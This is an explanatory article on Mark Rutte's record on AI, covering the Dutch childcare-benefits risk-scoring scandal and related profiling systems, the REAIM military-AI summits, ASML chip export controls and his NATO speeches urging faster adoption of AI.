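# Mark Rutte on AI in defence, as Dutch prime minister and NATO Secretary General

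## Who is Mark Rutte, and how did government algorithms fail while he was prime minister?

Mark Rutte (born 1967) was prime minister of the Netherlands from October 2010 to July 2024 and has been Secretary General of NATO since 1 October 2024. He headed four consecutive coalition cabinets, for most of that time as leader of the centre-right VVD. Neither office carries much power to decide alone. A Dutch prime minister chairs the council of ministers and speaks for the cabinet, but each minister runs a department and answers to parliament for it, and the prime minister cannot simply order a minister to change policy. The NATO Secretary General chairs the meetings, leads the international staff and acts as spokesman, but has no military command. The 32 member states (the Allies) make the decisions by consensus.

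Rutte's cabinets first dealt with artificial intelligence in the welfare system. Several Dutch agencies used risk-scoring models, software that ranks people or applications by the estimated likelihood of error or fraud so that officials can check the highest-scoring cases. The worst failure was the childcare-benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), in which the tax service wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay their benefits. The scandal brought down Rutte's third cabinet.

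### The childcare-benefits scandal

The allowance at the centre of the affair dates from 2005. The state covers part of what working or studying parents pay for registered daycare, from a third of the cost for high earners to 96% for the poorest. It pays in advance, based on the parents' own estimates, and the tax service settles up afterwards. In the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a committee of MPs that had questioned ministers under oath traced the trouble to the law that created the allowance. The Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, had recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet at the time left it out, arguing that an office paying so many benefits had to work like a machine.

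In 2009 the tax service began applying the law more harshly. Under its all-or-nothing rule, it reclaimed the whole year's allowance when parents had not paid their full share of the daycare bill. The State Advocate, the government's lawyer, had advised judging each case and lowering the allowance, though he thought the strict reading was also defensible. The service defended the strict reading in court and won, then extended it to missing signatures and other paperwork errors.

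All of that came before Rutte took office, but his cabinets added pressure to limit fraud. The 2010 coalition agreement promised a tougher line on benefit fraud and cut the tax service's budget. In 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected Dutch housing and healthcare benefits through fake addresses, and that June the cabinet set up a ministerial anti-fraud committee chaired by Rutte. His officials advised him to impress on other ministers that "everything, but everything must be done to limit fraud". The strategy that followed included more data exchange, risk profiles and a business case for every new measure. The benefits office received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it earned the money back each year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits, which gave it a reason to find fraud even where there was none.

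On the inquiry's evidence, Rutte bears responsibility for the climate that led to the scandal, but much less for the methods used. The inquiry found that each ministry stayed responsible for fraud in its own field and that his ministerial committee never specifically discussed the tax service's methods. In the autumn of 2013 the ministers softened a letter to parliament by adding that deliberate fraud differed from honest error. By then the hardline approach was in full force, and the committee had virtually no influence over it. Rutte told the inquiry in November 2020 that people carrying out the policy had perhaps come to feel their work was so important that they could cross boundaries. "That could never be a justification for what happened," he added. "But it did happen." He also agreed that an agency should never have to meet financial targets for catching fraud. The MPs concluded that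 he and three colleagues had helped to initiate the hardline approach, and that he knew of the problems from May 2019 at the latest.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) is the fullest account in English of the risk-scoring model that the tax service introduced in 2013. The developers built the model by comparing past applications that the service had classed as correct with those it had classed as incorrect, and a self-learning algorithm kept adjusting it. The model gave each new application points on several dozen indicators and added them up to get a risk score. The system automatically approved low-scoring applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for review. The official could label an applicant a fraudster but had no information about why the score was high.

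One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The national data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated its use in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* ("The processing of the nationality of childcare-benefit applicants"), dated July 2020. The authority concluded that the service could have managed with less intrusive data and that nothing objectively justified the distinction, which made it discriminatory as well as unlawful. The violation lasted from March 2016 to October 2018. According to the authority's *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), which fined the finance minister €2.75 million, the minister admitted that non-Dutch applicants who also scored on other indicators had been more likely to be checked.

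Amnesty went further and called the practice racial profiling. The government replied that looking at citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. That defence is weak because a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship is a question about nationality, even if it lumps all foreigners together.

Press coverage often confused this indicator with dual nationality. The tax service should have stopped keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that over 1.4 million were still on file in May 2018 and that the entry affected people's chances of an allowance. The model counted only applicants without Dutch nationality as non-Dutch, so a parent with a Dutch and a Turkish passport gained no points from that indicator. However, officials also ran their own searches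 by nationality. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. DutchNews (2021) reported that the tax service had also admitted singling out about 11,000 families for scrutiny as dual nationals, which the citizenship indicator does not explain.

### From a flag to a debt

This invented case uses the real rules and rates to show how the system worked. A single mother with a low income and no Dutch passport has daycare costs of €12,500 a year. The state advances 96% of this, or €12,000, and she must pay the other €500. When she renews her allowance in 2017, the model adds points for her citizenship to those for other indicators, which gives her one of the highest scores. The service suspends her payments. An official who cannot see what raised her score asks for her contract, her timesheets and proof that she paid her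 share of the past year's costs. She can document €400 of the €500.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, she is entitled to nothing for that year and must repay the full €12,000. If the service had based the allowance on the costs she could prove, as the State Advocate's advice allowed, she would have kept 96% of €12,400, or €11,904, and repaid €96.

Ordinarily, she could ask for a personal repayment plan, with instalments based on her means and, as a rule, no further collection after two years. But if the service decides that the debt arose from malice or gross negligence, she must repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments of €500, each as much as her own contribution for a whole year. If she misses payments, the service can seize her car or force the sale of her home. It applied the label "malice or gross negligence" to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. In a later sample,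 the label was unjustified in 94% of cases by present-day criteria. An internal memo of February 2016 proposed applying it automatically to any childcare debt above €3,000, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests. Amnesty describes this threshold as actual practice, but the parliamentary committee, which received the memo only after its last hearing, could not establish what had become of the proposal.

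### How much of the harm came from the model?

In that example the model decides who gets checked. The size of the debt comes from a rule that officials chose and judges approved.

In October 2012, before the model existed, the head of the tax service warned the responsible state secretary that full repayment was costing clients of one childminding agency sums close to a normal annual salary. Many of the best-known victims came to the service's attention through a team set up in 2013, rather than the model. The team pursued "facilitators", people who organised fraud on a large scale. When it suspected a childcare agency, the benefits office stopped the allowances of all the agency's clients and then demanded papers from each of them. Officials spoke of an 80/20 approach, 80% guilty and 20% innocent, but had no figures to support the ratio. In the case that the National Ombudsman made public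 in 2017, investigators had already found no evidence of fraud at the agency.

Two legal scholars gave the inquiry somewhat different answers on whether the law had left the tax service any choice. Professor Marseille was convinced that the courts would have accepted a proportionate rule if the service had adopted one. Professor Zijlstra thought that the case law had left almost no room for leniency, and that an earlier reversal by the judges was conceivable but unlikely. The Council of State reversed its own case law in October 2019, before the cabinet had changed the rules, which suggests that the statute had not required the harsh reading. Ministers had received signals about the size of the repayments since 2012 and passed the problem between two departments.

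So the model did not create the ruinous debts, but it did make the checks fall more heavily on foreigners. It also flagged parents without giving officials a reason, so parents had nothing definite to rebut. It is uncertain how many of the victims the model selected. The House had excluded risk profiles that included nationality from the 2020 committee's remit, and Amnesty described the model as a small but important part of the affair. A second, broader inquiry, published as the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and law"), blamed cabinet, parliament, implementing agencies and courts. Its members found that the use of data against fraud had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment. They also blamed bad laws, budget cuts and MPs who had themselves pushed for toughness, and warned that "it could happen again tomorrow" because the underlying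 patterns remained.

Rutte tendered his cabinet's resignation on 15 January 2021, four weeks after the first inquiry reported. In *Statement by Prime Minister Mark Rutte on the government's resignation* (2021), he called the report "uncompromising but fair" and said that mistakes at every level of the political, administrative and legal system had done thousands of parents a great injustice. He said political responsibility lay with the sitting government "and nowhere else". He promised a completely new benefits system and the publication of documents behind cabinet decisions. The habit of withholding such documents to protect officials' policy views had become known as the Rutte doctrine. He did not mention algorithms, nationality or discrimination in the statement. In parliament a few days later, according to DutchNews' *Mark Rutte attacked on all sides in childcare benefit scandal debate*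 (2021), he denied that much of the scandal was a direct result of racism in the tax service, though he accepted that institutional racism "will occur in the Netherlands". The cabinet stayed on as caretaker, his party won the election in March, and he formed a fourth cabinet in January 2022.

### SyRI, the blacklist and the student grants

Three other systems failed in the same years. Only one, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), was a risk-scoring model run by social security bodies. It let public bodies link their files on tax, benefits, housing and more, and flag residents of chosen neighbourhoods for possible fraud. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because outsiders could not see or verify how the system reached its results. The court declared the legislation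 non-binding. The cabinet did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

The tax service's *Fraude Signalering Voorziening* (FSV) was a blacklist on which staff registered signs of possible fraud, and it did damage without any scoring model. The list had no statutory basis, and its entries were often incorrect (European Data Protection Board, *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'*). The service took FSV offline in February 2020. In April 2022 the Dutch data protection authority imposed a record fine of €3.7 million, and its chairman said 270,000 people had been on the list, many of them wrongly labelled as fraudsters for over six years (Associated Press, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). The fine was larger than the €2.75 million fine in the childcare case because the list covered much more than benefits (DutchNews, 2022). Both fines were mostly symbolic, since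 one part of the state was paying another.

DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile from 2012 to 2023 to choose which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The profile gave higher scores to younger students, those in vocational education and those living close to their parents. It contained no field for ethnicity, yet it selected students with a migration background far more often. In March 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination, and that November his successor set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. Deleting a nationality field, as the tax service had done in 2018, evidently does not prevent discrimination when other fields carry the same information.

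### What his cabinets changed

Dutch AI policy began with economic aims. The third Rutte cabinet's Strategic Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence (SAPAI) of October 2019 focused on business use, skills and research, though one of its three tracks covered the protection of public values. After the scandal, the emphasis moved towards those values. In November 2022 the state secretary for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, presented a values-driven digitalisation agenda, the *Werkagenda*, promising citizens more control over their data and a government that explains its algorithms. A public algorithm register opened that December. In January 2023 the data protection authority started a unit to coordinate the supervision of algorithms, with a budget due to grow from €1 million in 2023 to €3.6 million in 2026. In January 2024 the cabinet published a government-wide vision on generative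 AI, in which it welcomed the technology on condition that its use was safe and fair. Weeks earlier, it had told civil servants that they should generally not use chatbots the state had no contract for.

The register is the reform aimed most directly at secrecy, but it had little practical effect under Rutte. Publication was mostly voluntary. In October 2024, three months after he left office, the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across central government and found about 5% of them in the register. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433. Agencies also describe their own systems, so the register would have repeated false statements like those the tax service made to the data protection authority. When the authority first asked about nationality, in July 2017, the tax service answered that it held no data on dual nationality and did not use nationality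 to select childcare applicants for extra checks. The director of the benefits office corrected those answers in April 2019.

The supervisor's unit brings regulators together and publishes regular reports on algorithmic risks. The unit brought no new power to fine. The supervisor could already issue fines under privacy law, but did so only after the damage was done. Two earlier and less visible decisions did more for parents. The tax service removed the citizenship indicator in October 2018, and the cabinet replaced the all-or-nothing rule with proportionate repayment in December 2019. The new benefits system that Rutte promised on the day he resigned was not introduced while he was in office. Three years after that promise, the second inquiry was still urging politicians to have the courage to abolish the old system.

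The EU AI Act imposes stronger duties. Rutte's cabinets backed the Act and its approach of setting stricter rules for riskier uses. It lists systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk and requires public bodies to register them in an EU database, though as of 2026 this requirement has not yet taken effect. The Act does not cover military systems, which the Dutch government addressed separately in 2023 at the first REAIM summit on military AI.

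The argument over profiling continues. In June 2026 Amnesty International (2026) again listed Dutch social-fraud detection as an example of harmful risk profiling, alongside Danish and French systems. Compensation is also unfinished. The cabinet had promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000; some 42,000 people had come forward by mid-2021, and well over 60,000 had applied when registration closed at the end of 2023. In 2026 the Dutch government still has a state secretary, Sandra Palmen, whose whole portfolio is redress for the benefits scandal. Palmen, a jurist, was a coordinator inside the benefits office in March 2017 when she wrote the internal memo recommending compensation for parents, which her managers decided not to follow.

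## What did his governments do about military AI and chip exports?

In February 2023 Rutte's fourth cabinet hosted REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), the first international summit on military AI, where the United States, China and dozens of other states endorsed a non-binding text. Three weeks later the cabinet announced legally binding export licence requirements for some of the machines that make advanced chips. Ministers led both efforts, and Rutte contributed mostly through talks with foreign leaders. Searches in Dutch and English, though not exhaustive, found no individual remark by him on military AI from his years as prime minister.

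### The summit in The Hague

The Dutch parliament had asked for something stronger in a 2021 motion, which called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traced the summit to that motion. By the time foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra announced the summit at the UN in September 2022, the subject had widened to all military uses of AI and the aim had become an agenda that would "ultimately" lead to international agreements. The Dutch government's announcement, *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence*, listed the dangers as lack of human control, escalation and unclear responsibility.

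Rutte and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, agreed in Seoul that November to co-host the summit, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Gezamenlijke verklaring over de totstandkoming van een strategisch partnerschap* (2022) ("Joint declaration on the establishment of a strategic partnership"). The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised it, with Hoekstra and defence minister Kajsa Ollongren as hosts. About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups came to The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, Sterling (2023) reported in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*. Ukraine did not attend, and Israel took part but did not sign.

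In *Speech Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the opening of the REAIM Summit*, Hoekstra (2023) argued that states had banned dum-dum bullets and chemical weapons only after seeing what they did, but could act first with AI because it "has not been unleashed on the battlefield". That was already doubtful, since Ukraine was using AI-assisted targeting against Russia. The next day, in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table*, Hoekstra (2023) compared the moment to 1995, when states outlawed blinding laser weapons before anyone had deployed them. He added that AI was "no more than a code" and so needed different methods from traditional arms control. The laser comparison also supports his critics, because the laser protocol is a binding ban on one kind of weapon, and states could ban a kind of AI weapon in the same way without banning code.

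The 25-point Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) warns that adopting AI too late may leave a state at a military disadvantage, and that adopting it too early may cause inadvertent harm. Its endorsers commit to working to ensure that humans remain "responsible and accountable for decisions". They recognise that personnel should understand a system's limits, including biased data, a lesson the Dutch state had just learned from the childcare-benefits scandal. They also invite states to write national strategies and share what they learn.

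One point calls for human oversight "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?* interpreted this wording as a loophole. It could equally be a warning that people who are rushed or tired make poor overseers.

Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told Reuters that states could now develop military AI as they saw fit "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'", and asked where the enforcement mechanism was. The Call to Action has no such mechanism. It does not define responsible use, require any reporting or give anyone the job of judging a breach. The Dutch motion had asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the Call to Action does not address them, and neither "autonomous" nor "weapon" appears in the text.

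The vagueness helped bring in the major powers. A UN expert group in Geneva had discussed autonomous weapons for years, but it decides by consensus, and the United States was among the states opposing a binding agreement. The Hague document did not require the US or China to change anything, and both endorsed it.

Counts of the endorsers differ. The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023), which is the better source, has 57 names, and Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) also gives 57. News reports from the closing day gave 60 or "more than 60". The higher figure was probably rounded or provisional, or included countries that had only attended. Reuters also gave "more than 60" as the number of countries in the closing group photograph, and Courthouse News counted over 80 countries present, 20 of which had not signed.

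### The American declaration

The United States presented its own text at the summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It is also non-binding, but it does deal with weapons, and the February version called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in AI weapons systems. Human Rights Watch challenged the United States to define "appropriate" and to start negotiating binding law instead.

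A revised version followed in November 2023, and the Netherlands endorsed it. It is closer to working instructions for armed forces than the Call to Action is. It covers legal reviews of weapons, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The revision dropped a sentence on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China, which had endorsed the Call to Action, did not endorse the revision. Its representative in The Hague, Jian Tan, had said that countries should oppose seeking "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and should work through the UN.

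### What Rutte himself said about AI

Rutte's name is on several agreements about military AI, all with South Korea. At the NATO summit in Vilnius in July 2023, he and South Korean President Yoon Suk-yeol praised the first REAIM meeting over lunch, according to djournal.kr's *President Yoon Suk-yeol has a luncheon with Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte*. That December, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Joint statement between the Government of the Republic of Korea* (2023), the two leaders reaffirmed their commitment to developing international norms on military AI and to co-hosting a second summit in 2024. Because officials negotiate such statements line by line, they show what Rutte was willing to put his name to but are weak evidence of his own opinion.

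When Rutte himself spoke about AI, he spoke about business. Rutte (2019), in *Speech by Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the trade dinner in Boston*, named robotics and AI as a field where Dutch and Massachusetts companies could "push the boundaries" together. The next day he toured the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where, according to MIT News' *Prime Minister Mark Rutte of the Netherlands tours MIT*, he asked how self-assembling robotic blocks could move and still stay attached to each other. Neither the speech nor the account of the tour mentions defence. In December 2023 he led a semiconductor trade mission to the US, with talks on AI planned at Microsoft and Nvidia.

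### Autonomous weapons and the Reaper

Dutch policy on autonomous weapons is more specific than the Call to Action. Since 2016 the government has held that weapons must stay under meaningful human control. On its advisers' recommendation, it applies this standard to the whole process of planning an attack. Commanders choose the target, weapon, area and time, and weigh the likely harm to civilians, so nobody has to approve each shot at the last moment. In 2022 the cabinet, together with several other European governments, including those of France and Germany, backed a ban on autonomous weapons that operate entirely outside human control or cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulation of the rest.

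The Goalkeeper, a Dutch-developed gun system that defends warships, shows why the cabinet did not want to ban all autonomous weapons. In automatic mode it detects an incoming missile by radar, tracks it and opens fire faster than a sailor could react. That makes it an autonomous weapon by the definition above, but it fires at missiles close to the ship, and the crew can switch it off.

Campaigners want a stricter treaty. Amnesty International asked people at REAIM to sign a petition for a ban on killer robots, and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, belongs to the international coalition Stop Killer Robots. They argue that a machine cannot understand the value of a life or reliably recognise a surrendering soldier, and that nobody could properly answer for its mistakes. The coalition accepts rules instead of a ban for some systems, so it is closer to the Dutch position than the slogans suggest,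 but it wants to outlaw every autonomous weapon that targets people, which the Dutch approach does not do.

The campaigners have a good argument that approving an attack at the planning stage is not enough for human control, because a commander who approves an area in the morning has not judged who will be there in the afternoon. Limits on how long and how widely a weapon may search would reduce that problem, and the regulatory half of the Dutch approach allows for them. But without a treaty, each state decides whether to adopt such limits, and a single government can block a treaty in Geneva.

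In June 2023 the defence ministry announced that it would arm its MQ-9 Reapers, large American drones that the Netherlands had bought for surveillance. A crew on the ground flies the Reaper over a satellite link and watches its camera images. Software may hold the aircraft on course, but the crew chooses the target and decides whether to fire, so an armed Reaper is not an autonomous weapon. That distinction would weaken if software began to propose targets and the crew approved them with little time to check. People also object to armed drones because they make it easier to use force at no risk to one's own side, and that objection applies however much control the crew has.

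### What became of REAIM after Rutte

Rutte left office in July 2024, so nearly everything that followed from the summit happened under his successors' governments. South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul that September. More than 60 countries endorsed its Blueprint for Action, including the US but not China. The Netherlands and South Korea then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, which adopted their resolution on military AI in 2024 (79/239) and another in 2025 (80/58). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a research school in Singapore, describes the resolutions as a way to bring REAIM's ideas to more states. The 2025 resolution also called for three days of informal talks in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026.

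The Hague summit had also announced a Global Commission of experts (GC REAIM). Its chair was Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, and its members included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh. Its final report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), mainly argues that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the earliest stage and keep to them throughout its life. Rutte's successor as prime minister, Dick Schoof, presented the commission's guidelines at the UN on 24 September 2025. He urged states to sign a binding agreement keeping the use of nuclear weapons under human control, according to WORLD's *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes* (2025).

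The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, did not adopt that proposal. RSIS found only two of the commission's five core recommendations in the outcome document. The nuclear agreement, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts were missing. The document is otherwise more practical than the Call to Action. Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) recommends audit trails, incident reporting, testing against defined uses, and a responsible-AI officer in relevant government departments. It also warns that AI capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking them, and mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as possibilities.

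Fewer states endorsed the A Coruña declaration. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending had endorsed it. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, still without the US or China. Eight NATO Allies are missing from that list, all of which had endorsed the Call to Action three years earlier: the US, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia.

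Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the US and Europe had made some governments hesitant, and an adviser on the process said others were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while Russia and China move fast. The drop in support fits his account, but it is unclear from a single summit, held when transatlantic relations were strained, how much the firmer wording mattered.

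### ASML and the chip machines

The Dutch government had more influence over AI hardware than over military doctrine because ASML, the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, is based near Eindhoven. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and light of a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. ASML's best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and can print details of about 38 nanometres in one exposure. Its EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and can print details of about 13 nanometres. The leading AI chips depend on these finer patterns, which fit more transistors on a chip and let it do more calculations for the same electricity.

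In October 2022 the US restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The aim, according to the Associated Press' *Biden hosts Netherlands prime minister for talks on semiconductors, Ukraine* (2023), was to limit China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, maintain supercomputers and make advanced semiconductors. Washington needed Dutch help to limit China's chipmaking, because a Chinese factory with the right machines from the Dutch company ASML could produce chips that American companies were no longer allowed to sell to China.

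Under pressure from the first Trump administration, the Netherlands had refused since 2019 to let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China. But the company sold €2 billion worth of older ones there in 2021, as Al Jazeera's *Biden, Dutch PM Rutte discuss China, Ukraine at White House meet* noted. The older machines matter because a factory can use their deep ultraviolet (DUV) light to expose the same layer several times and get a finer pattern, though this is slower and wastes more chips.

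President Biden received Rutte at the White House on 17 January 2023. *U.S. President Biden and Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte meet* (International Business Times, 2023) quotes the president's press secretary confirming that the export limits "did come up". Later that month, Rutte told reporters that his government would say very little about the matter because it was so sensitive. He also had commercial reasons for caution. China was the Netherlands' second-largest source of imports, and his economy minister had publicly defended the trade weeks before (Fortune, 2023).

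The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the new controls in March 2023, three weeks after China endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague. From 1 September, ASML needed a licence to export its more advanced DUV machines outside the EU. Schreinemacher cited military use of the resulting chips as one reason. The rule did not mention China. It also did not affect machines already delivered, and days before it took effect the Chinese company Huawei began selling a phone with an advanced chip made in China without EUV.

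Rutte showed more enthusiasm for chip cooperation with South Korea. After Yoon toured ASML's headquarters in December 2023, Rutte called their plans "a real win-win situation" (Associated Press' *The Netherlands, South Korea step up strategic partnership including cooperation on semiconductors*).

When Rutte met Xi Jinping in Beijing on 27 March 2024, Xi told him that "no power can stop" China's scientific and technological progress and that the Chinese people had a right to development, according to Table.Media's *Xi warns Rutte of tech confrontation during meeting in Beijing* (2024). Chinese state television, quoted by the Associated Press (2024), also reported that Xi said technological barriers lead to division and confrontation. Rutte told reporters that Dutch measures were never aimed at one country and that his government tried to limit their impact. The Dutch licensing rule does apply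 to every destination outside the EU, but the Netherlands adopted it after months of pressure from a US government that openly wanted to hold back China's chip industry. In September 2024, two months after Rutte left office, the Schoof cabinet extended the licence requirement to more of ASML's older DUV machines.

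## What has Rutte said about AI as NATO Secretary General?

As prime minister, Rutte spoke about AI mainly as a business opportunity. At NATO he has presented it as something the Allies must adopt faster than Russia and China do. He seldom describes what the software would be for, and often mentions AI only in a list, next to quantum computing or space. He said more at a panel in Davos in January 2025, and when reporters in Brussels asked him about encryption on 7 December 2026.

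### The "wartime mindset" speech

On 12 December 2024 Rutte spoke in Brussels at the invitation of Carnegie Europe, a think tank. He addressed the citizens of NATO countries directly because he wanted them to put pressure on their politicians. In the speech, *To Prevent War, NATO Must Spend More* (Rutte, 2024), he told them that the Allies faced no imminent military threat but were not ready for what was coming in four to five years. He said it was time to "shift to a wartime mindset", by which he mostly meant higher defence spending and faster arms production.

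Rutte asked governments to place big orders, sign long-term contracts, change outdated procurement rules and "embrace risk and invest in the pool of innovators". As an example of a bad rule, he said one country requires the rear door of an armoured personnel carrier to open to the left, another to the right and a third upwards, so they cannot easily buy the same vehicle. He urged arms companies to take risks, find answers to drone swarms and add shifts and production lines. In the discussion afterwards, he told them to stop complaining that they needed ten-year contracts, and pointed out that South Korean firms were already winning European orders. He said citizens should tell banks and pension funds that refusing to invest in defence was unacceptable.

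Rutte mentioned AI twice. He said that China was investing massively in technologies including AI, quantum computing and space, and that all this would help it with planning, command and control, and targeting. When the moderator asked about the lessons of Ukraine, Rutte said that the Allies would need both traditional heavy equipment and the latest technology, "including what we can learn from AI". He was more specific about China's military uses of AI than about NATO's.

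He also argued that innovation and joint purchasing could reduce how much allies need to spend on defence. If allies spent more without spending better, he said, they would need at least 4% of GDP and still could not defend themselves, because their forces would lack the newest technology.

### Speed over perfection at Davos

Six weeks later, on 23 January 2025, Rutte joined a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, asked which change would most affect the balance of power. Rutte chose drones for now, because $400 Ukrainian drones were destroying Russian tanks worth millions. He added that AI would "also be transformative" in how NATO countries fight their wars, according to NATO's transcript.

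He then said the Allies were too slow because NATO brings out equipment only when it rates a nine or a ten out of ten, while Ukraine can settle for a six or a seven. "Speed is of the essence, not perfection," he said, and warned that slow innovation would force the Allies to spend even more.

When the discussion turned to AI, Rutte blamed traditional structures and bureaucracy for holding it back. He seemed to have three situations in mind. In peacetime, armed forces have to seek out start-ups and universities, and NATO has programmes for this, such as its accelerator DIANA, but the people in the system are used to buying tanks and fighter jets. When hostile states use sabotage and cyberattacks, governments need new technology quickly, and he was pleased that NATO had managed to get it quickly. He had already mentioned its use of sea drones to protect cables in the Baltic. In open war, Ukraine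 has to introduce the newest technology every two weeks, and Russia copies it in another two weeks.

### Does the argument hold in peacetime?

The example of cheap drones supports Rutte's argument. If only one $400 drone in twenty hits its target, Ukraine still spends just $8,000 on drones for each tank it destroys, and a perfect drone that arrives a year late is no use during that year. The example of the personnel carriers supports him too. A door that opens to the left is no safer than one that opens to the right, so dropping the requirement doesn't make anyone less safe.

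AI that sorts information or proposes targets fails in a different way. Suppose software watches 1,000 ships in the Baltic, one of which is about to cut a cable. The software spots the saboteur but also wrongly flags 5% of the others, so the navy has 51 ships to check, 50 of them innocent. A commander might accept that in wartime, but in peacetime boarding the wrong foreign ship can cause a diplomatic crisis, and crews who have chased dozens of false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. A worse mistake, such as firing on an airliner or a Russian patrol, could start the war that Rutte wants to deter.

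Rutte's comparison also doesn't explain how Ukraine knows that a system deserves a six. Ukrainian units use the system against the Russian army and soon see what fails, so the two-week cycle that impressed him tests systems as well as supplying them. Forces at peace have to get the same information from trials and exercises, which take time. If they skip these tests, they may discover only in combat that a system its manufacturer rates a six is really a four.

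Rutte could fairly answer that delay is dangerous too. The Allies could also give an unfinished system to a few units, restrict what it may do and improve it through software updates. That would be quicker than traditional procurement and safer than buying thousands of untested copies. But someone would have to decide which faults are serious enough to stop a release, and retest the system after each update. At Davos, Rutte asked for speed with "enough quality", without explaining how much is enough or who should judge it. He didn't mention testing or NATO's own Principles of Responsible Use for AI, which include reliability.

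The month before, Rutte had advised governments to "embrace risk", but he was talking about the risk that they may lose money by backing a start-up. That is different from the risk that a weapon could misidentify its target and kill soldiers or civilians who had no say in the investment.

A year after Davos, Rutte's emphasis had shifted slightly. After a meeting of defence ministers on 12 February 2026, he told reporters, "We need quantity, and we need quality, and we need it quickly", referring to military production in general (NATO, 2026). His opening statement praised Ukraine's "tech revolution" and its drones but did not mention AI.

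### Is AI good for democracy?

Thompson ended the Davos panel by asking how to save Western democracy. Rutte replied that AI was "on balance" very good news for democracy because it gives people access to "a huge fund of wisdom and information". He said many of his friends had given up Google and now searched with AI tools. He also said voters were abandoning the centrist parties because those parties had no answers on migration or on how to combat climate change while keeping the economy competitive, and that this had "nothing to do with AI".

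Rutte had a point about the parties, since it is easy to blame technology for an election result that has ordinary political causes. His optimism about AI has much weaker support. He based it on his friends' habits and considered AI only as something voters consult, although other people can use the same tools to produce convincing fake articles, voices and pictures. His phrase "on balance" implies drawbacks, but he did not name any.

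Six weeks earlier in Brussels, a questioner had asked Rutte about Romania, which had just annulled a presidential election over Russian interference. Rutte called the events very worrying and compared them with Russian interference in Moldova. He did not mention AI then either, whether as a tool for spreading disinformation or for detecting it.

### Cloud computing and digital sovereignty

Rutte spoke about AI again on 24 November 2025, at NATO's third Cloud Conference in Brussels. He warned an audience of 500 people from governments, companies and universities that adversaries were advancing in AI and quantum computing, according to a summary by NATO (2025), which lists Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as the growing threats. "We must accelerate cloud adoption – or we will fall behind," he said.

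Rutte called on the Allies to carry out NATO's policy on cloud and edge computing, along with a software project called ACE, so that they could share data and make decisions faster. Cloud computing uses shared processing power and storage in large data centres. Edge computing uses smaller computers on or near the ship, vehicle or drone that collects the data, so that they can react quickly and keep working if an enemy jams the connection. Military AI often needs both, because developers train a model in a data centre and troops then run it in the field. Rutte cited Ukraine, which had moved rapidly to the cloud to limit the damage from Russian attacks. He also said that the Allies could use their growing defence budgets to pay for AI, cyber defence and cloud services.

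Rutte acknowledged concerns about digital sovereignty, a state's ability to control its own data and systems, and recommended balancing national control with collective capabilities. This is difficult for European Allies because the largest cloud companies are American, so a European defence ministry that uses them depends partly on the goodwill of the US government.

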